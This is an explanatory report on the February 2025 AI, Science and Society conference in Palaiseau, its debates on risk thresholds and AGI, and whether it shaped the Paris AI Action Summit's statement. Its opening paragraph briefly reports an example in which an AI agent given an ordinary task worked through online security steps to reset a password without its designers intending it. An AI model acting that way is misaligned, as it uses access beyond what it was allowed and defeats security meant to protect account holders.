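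Speakers at the closing roundtable disagreed about whether to regard AI as a tool. Brynjolfsson described it as a tool that changes how people work, and Aghion said that true agents, systems that pursue goals on their own, did not exist yet. Bengio thought it wishful to keep treating these systems as mere tools when companies were trying to build agents. The day before, Ece Kamar, who studies AI agents, had given an example that supports Bengio's view, in which an agent with an ordinary task worked through online security steps to reset a password, although its designers had not intended this.

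### Thresholds for frontier AI

On the morning of 7 February, the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute ran a two-hour session on risk thresholds for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. A threshold is a point set in advance beyond which a developer or government must take extra precautions. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union had agreed to try to identify such thresholds.

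A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training a model. That amount is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and it can miss gains from using more computation when the model runs. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm. In US aviation, for example, the limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour.

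OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the official agenda, lists two panels, both with Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as moderator. The first, on whether to have thresholds at all, had five speakers:

- Jan Brauner, EU AI Office
- Chris Meserole, Frontier Model Forum, an industry body
- Malcolm Murray, SaferAI
- Véronique Rouyer, OECD Nuclear Energy Agency
- Peng Wei, an aerospace engineer at George Washington University

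The second panel, on setting thresholds in practice, had Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Jade Leung of the UK institute, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence and Maeve Ryan of Meta. Karine Perset of the OECD also presented an expert survey, probably the one published that August as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025).

The speakers did not agree on any numbers for risk thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that many doubted AI could set thresholds the way aviation and nuclear power do, because AI systems change quickly, have many uses and have caused few recorded accidents from which to estimate probabilities. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

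Another difficulty was estimating risk from capability. If a test shows that a model can help with one step in making a pathogen, turning that into a probability of deaths requires guesses about how many people would try, how many could manage the other steps and how many the police would catch. Small changes in these guesses could change the result a lot. This may be why developers mostly set capability thresholds, which they can at least test.

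Participants saw some agreement among developers on which dangers to cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI acting autonomously. They also warned against groupthink. They said that how safe is safe enough is a value judgement, so the public and civil society should help set thresholds. They left open what should happen when a model crosses one.

### Was there a consensus on AGI?

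IP Paris wrote that AGI had "sparked intense debate" and that a consensus had then emerged that it did not yet exist and might never exist in its classical definition. Speakers probably did agree that AGI did not yet exist, since no account has any of them claiming that it did. It is doubtful that they also agreed it might never exist. Jordan, the most prominent critic of the AGI race, told the audience that AGI "will happen someday, I don't say it won't", according to Dawn. LeCun disliked the term because he considers human intelligence specialized, but he was proposing a route to human-level AI.

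Bengio's views fit the claim even less well, because his fear that people could eventually lose control of AI makes little sense if very capable AI is unlikely. In *The future of AI*, his later slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, he showed benchmark trends "towards AGI" and argued that it should be a global public good. IP Paris left his talk out of its summary, which made it easier to describe a consensus.

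The choice of speakers also matters. Jordan chaired the conference, and its published description already criticized the idea of "human-like" AI. None of the twenty speakers on the home page came from OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies whose forecasts he attacked. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers worried about advanced AI, were at the IASEAI conference elsewhere in Paris on the same two days. According to the available accounts, several of the most prominent speakers thought that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence. Not all of them were relaxed about risk. Schölkopf, who called language models "far from AGI", co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) with Bengio, Mindermann and others.

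These opinions date from February 2025, and later AI results bear on some of them. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Two months later Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). These proofs, which computers can check line by line, are strong evidence against LeCun's argument that errors must multiply, and Jordan's remark that "humans are way smarter than machines" no longer holds for much of mathematics. The proofs are weaker evidence on whether a system can learn how the physical world works mainly from text, because mathematics is already written down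 and a program can check whether a proof is right. LeCun, who has left Meta to build world models, said at the VivaTech fair in 2026 that he still saw no path to human-level intelligence through language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Bengio's concern about agents looks better founded than it did, and in February 2026 he called their rapid rise a notable change since the first safety report, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The proofs do not settle whether AI will raise growth across the economy, whether Jordan's markets would work, or who should control the technology.

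## The conference's place in the government's summit week

Governments took up the question of who should control AI the following week, at the summit in the Grand Palais. The French government presented the conference as the start of that discussion and put it first in the calendar for AI Action Week. These were the main events, according to the French Foreign Ministry and the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*:

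| Date | Event | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 February | AI, Science and Society conference | IP Paris campus, Palaiseau |
| 8–9 February | Cultural weekend for the public | National library (Saturday) and the Conciergerie (Sunday) |
| 10 February | Forum of talks and roundtables, then a dinner for leaders | Grand Palais and the Élysée |
| 11 February | Plenary session of heads of state and government | Grand Palais |
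| 11 February | Business Day for companies and investors | Station F, a start-up campus |

The week's events were held at different times and places for different audiences. The cultural weekend was free and open to everyone, and visitors to the national library could chat with AI imitations of King François I and the novelist Marguerite Duras, according to the French Ministry of Culture. The public investment bank Bpifrance, the industry groups France Digitale and Numeum, and Station F ran the Business Day. La French Tech's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* described it as an integral part of the official programme. Only the forum on 10 February was meant to bring researchers, companies, artists, campaigners and governments together.

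Officials often used the figure of "a hundred" other events, but for different sets of events. The Foreign Ministry counted more than 100 on 11 February alone. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, told a committee of the National Assembly on 5 February that the whole week had about a hundred, including the scientific days, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). In the press kit, the figure of about 100 refers to preparatory events held around the world in the preceding months.

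The government was also inconsistent about whether the conference belonged to the summit or only preceded it. Bouverot's introduction to the press kit dates the summit 6 to 11 February, but a few pages later the kit gives the dates as 10 and 11 February. The French government's *France 2030* (2025), a press release from the summit's first day, gives the longer dates. IP Paris also used the longer dates, and called its conference the "scientific days" of the summit.

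### Why the week began with science

The stated reason was that leaders should know the evidence before making decisions. According to the press kit, discussions would begin with science and "the latest known and universally recognized academic elements" on AI. Researchers would present their work in Palaiseau, and leaders would then hold discussions during the week.

This order is sensible, but it doesn't describe the conference very well, because much of what the speakers presented was new or disputed. Jordan and Mallat disagreed about when to regulate, and Aghion and Bengio disagreed about whether AI agents already existed. The closest thing to an agreed body of evidence was the *International AI Safety Report*, which had one plenary on the second afternoon.

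The summit's organizers also had a slogan, "science, solutions and standards", for what they wanted governments and companies to develop together. Science came first in the week, but in the press kit's chapter on trusted AI, the organizers credited the Bletchley Park summit with starting work on a solid scientific consensus. They wrote that the time had now come for technical solutions and common standards.

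The summit also had a clear economic aim, Bouverot told the deputies, which was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. The press kit has several pages on French research, including the nine AI Clusters, and a target of getting at least one French centre into the leading international rankings. A conference of famous researchers on a French campus was good publicity for these ambitions. AFP reported, in an article on the news site Space Daily, that Polytechnique was hosting the conference as a symbol of French excellence in AI.

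According to the press kit, Nobel laureates would be in Palaiseau, but none of the twenty speakers on the conference's home page had a Nobel Prize at the time. Aghion won the economics prize that October. AFP expected Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had won the chemistry prize, to be in Paris for the summit, but no account of the conference mentions him speaking there.

### The dinner, the speeches and the ministers

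Macron met some of the speakers before the conference opened. On 4 February he visited the Gustave Roussy cancer institute in Villejuif, outside Paris, and on 5 February he had dinner with LeCun and 20 other prominent researchers. The guests included Francis Bach and Bernhard Schölkopf, according to ELLIS. VOA (2025) had said beforehand that Nobel Prize winners would also attend.

The dinner may have been the researchers' best chance to influence the president, since it was small and private. AFP and ELLIS did not report what anyone said, so the dinner is evidence only that the researchers had access to him.

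Three people gave opening speeches the next morning. Bouverot said that science could "help us think through this revolution" and understand AI's effects on society. Laura Chaubard compared the moment to the Industrial Revolution and the spread of printing, and recalled that revolutionary France had founded École Polytechnique when the country needed to rebuild its society. Coulhon told the scientists it was their responsibility to see that world leaders were "equipped with the insights and questions emerging from your world", according to AFP's report in the Kuwait Times.

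IP Paris reported that three ministers came during the two days: Clara Chappaz (AI and digital affairs), Philippe Baptiste (higher education and research) and Thani Mohamed Soilihi (Francophonie and international cooperation). It did not report what they did there. Other events overlapped with the conference. Chappaz was due at the OECD in Paris at midday on 7 February to help launch a system for AI developers to report on how they follow a G7 code of conduct. That morning, the education ministry held its own event on AI in education in Sèvres, at the same time as the conference's scheduled symposium on the subject in Palaiseau.

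Coulhon's request to the scientists is hard to reconcile with his statement to News Tank Éducation & Recherche that the conference would not intrude on the summit's geopolitical discussions. Perhaps he wanted the researchers to provide evidence and leave the bargaining to governments. He followed that division himself when the interviewer asked how to balance regulation and innovation, declining to answer and saying he would wait for the researchers and the summit's conclusions.

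He also found it remarkable that only a few days separated a conference on fundamental science from political decisions. That also left little time to pass the conference's arguments on to the summit. Heads of state don't watch two days of lectures, so someone would have had to write a summary, hold a briefing or relay the arguments in person. The organizers did not mention a summary or a briefing. Bouverot, who opened the conference and was in charge of the summit, could have relayed the arguments herself, but there is no record that she did.

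### The other conference, at the OECD

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founded the year before, held a second conference on the same two days at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. The OECD announced that its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, would speak, along with three Nobel laureates: Geoffrey Hinton, the journalist Maria Ressa and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. According to the press kit, the laureates were to be at Palaiseau.

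The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for the summit, addressed to policymakers, researchers and companies, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The center, an American group that campaigned for AI regulation, had sent a representative. Its report was friendly but criticized the conference for drawing mostly people who were already committed to AI safety. The group thought the debate also had to include people who doubted the need for regulation.

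The Science Days seem to have issued nothing similar. The timetable on the IP Paris website ends with a closing speech, and IP Paris mentions no declaration, recommendations or vote in its account of the two days. It describes a consensus on AGI and a majority of scientists in favour of open-source AI (models that anyone can inspect and reuse). Without a vote, that majority can only be the organizers' impression of the discussions.

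It would have been hard to write a joint text anyway. IASEAI had gathered people who broadly agreed, whereas Jordan, Mallat, Allen and Bengio would have had to agree on wording about regulation. It was also awkward for IP Paris to make demands of the summit, since the Élysée had suggested the conference. The lack of a declaration fits Coulhon's promise to stay out of the negotiations, but it left the conference with no text to give the leaders he wanted to equip.

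### Did the conference prepare the summit's decisions?

IP Paris wrote on 10 February that the conference "paves the way for major AI decisions" and would influence public policy. This was a prediction, since the summit had only just begun. The dates are strong evidence that the conference did not influence the summit's main text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*.

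EU governments approved this statement by written procedure, voting without a meeting. The procedure opened on 5 February, the day before the conference. All the delegations had voted in favour by 19:09 on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The conference's first day in Palaiseau was due to end at 19:00, and Bengio, Allen, Brynjolfsson and Aghion had not given their talks by then.

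The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) records that officials in Brussels sent out the text again on 7 February for adoption in Paris, with "a minor update in the title". Other governments could still have asked for changes. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank, cites a report in The Times that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The final version still mentions the last two. So there was probably some late bargaining, but it was between governments, and the reported US demands were unrelated to the lectures in Palaiseau.

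The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has the support of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It lists science first among its three principles and includes the "academic and research communities" among the summit's participants. It does not mention the conference or the *International AI Safety Report*, although it praises the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for their work on safety. It also omits the IASEAI conference and its call to action, so having a text ready does not seem to have helped IASEAI get a mention. The signatories pointed to a panel that the United Nations was planning as a source of future scientific advice.

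Some of the statement's themes resemble what people said in Palaiseau. The signatories wanted to avoid market concentration, study AI's energy use and track its effects on jobs. But all three themes were in the press kit before the summit, and more than 700 people had been discussing such subjects in the summit's five working groups since the summer of 2024. One would expect this similarity if researchers and officials had been reading the same reports.

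Two links between the conference and the summit's projects are more specific:

- **Work.** At lunchtime on 7 February, the OECD was due to launch a survey in Palaiseau on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or assess people's work. It covered more than 6,000 firms in six countries. The summit's working group on jobs wanted a network of observatories to measure exactly this kind of thing, and the final statement supports such a network.
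- **Energy and the environment.** The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Feb 6-7* advertised the conference's sustainability symposium on the website of a new coalition that France was about to launch at the summit.

Neither link shows that the conference changed a decision. The plan for the observatories was already in the press kit, and Bouverot had told the deputies about the coalition two days before the symposium. At most, the conference gave both projects an audience and some evidence.

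In the summit chairs' *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Abhishek Singh of India and Henri Verdier of France say that the governance working group they led met for seven months. They count 29 states, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organizations as members. Universities and research institutes have no category of their own, though individual researchers may have taken part through the member organizations or states.

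Macron's speech at the end of 10 February, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), was mostly about the €109 billion of private investment that companies had promised for AI in France. He praised the researchers he had met in Villejuif. He also named Saclay, the area around Palaiseau, as a place to train more AI specialists, but did not mention that thousands of people had attended a conference there three days earlier.

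In the slides *Paris AI Summit summary*, Ali Knott, who works on AI at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, lists both scientific conferences as side events and asks how their content could get into the agreements that leaders sign. The evidence from Paris suggests that it has to arrive months before the summit. Aghion, for example, had co-chaired France's national AI commission with Bouverot long before then, and that probably gave his ideas more influence on French policy than his talk on 7 February did.

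### Safety and the limits of a separate science event

The United States and Britain did not sign the statement (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). A spokesperson for the British prime minister told Reuters that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes a fuller explanation, that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. US Vice President JD Vance said in his speech that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

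Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the organizers had removed almost all discussion of risk from the summit. He wrote that companies' safety frameworks were discussed in hotels around Paris, and the *International AI Safety Report* in a back room. He was not a neutral observer, since he had hoped that Paris would continue the work begun at Bletchley Park, but his complaint about the report is specific. At the conference in Palaiseau, by contrast, Bengio had a plenary for the whole audience and a roundtable on the same subject.

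The French organizers had already written in their press kit that safety and security were central to trust and that the summit would avoid no subject. They also wanted to take the public "from science fiction to reality". Bouverot told the deputies that the more people understood AI and tried it out, the more they would see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks. This is a reasonable way to teach the public about AI, but it is a poor answer to Bengio's concern about later systems, because trying out a chatbot in 2025 would not settle what those systems might do.

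The separate science days may even have made the problem worse. They gave researchers two full days and a large audience, which a crowded summit could not have done, but they were over by the time the leaders arrived. A president or prime minister who came for 10 and 11 February could easily have missed Bengio's report.

### What followed in 2026

A year later, IP Paris organized a much smaller event on the subject with Université PSL and HEC Paris. It took place at the Collège de France on the afternoon of 9 February 2026, shortly before the next summit in New Delhi. IP Paris said in its announcement that the event was meant to show how French research was helping to shape standards for AI.

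The programme had one keynote, by the physicist Giulio Biroli, and five shorter talks. All six scientific speakers came from schools belonging to PSL or IP Paris, including Vicky Kalogeiton, who had presented her work on video in Palaiseau. Only two AI Clusters, Hi! PARIS and PR[AI]RIE, were named as taking part. The event was closer to a showcase for two neighbouring groups of schools than the 2025 conference was, which had tried to involve researchers from around the world and all nine clusters.

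The connection with government was still strong, and this time politics was openly on the programme. Baptiste was to give the closing speech, and the new minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, was to speak near the start. Bouverot was to introduce a roundtable on AI governance, with Chappaz, by then France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI, among the speakers.

Safety researchers took part in the New Delhi summit itself. Stuart Russell and Mathias Cormann, who had both been part of the IASEAI conference in Paris, spoke in a session on international coordination. Russell argued that countries must govern AI together because its harms cross borders, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Cormann said that trust depended on governments and others discussing the evidence together.
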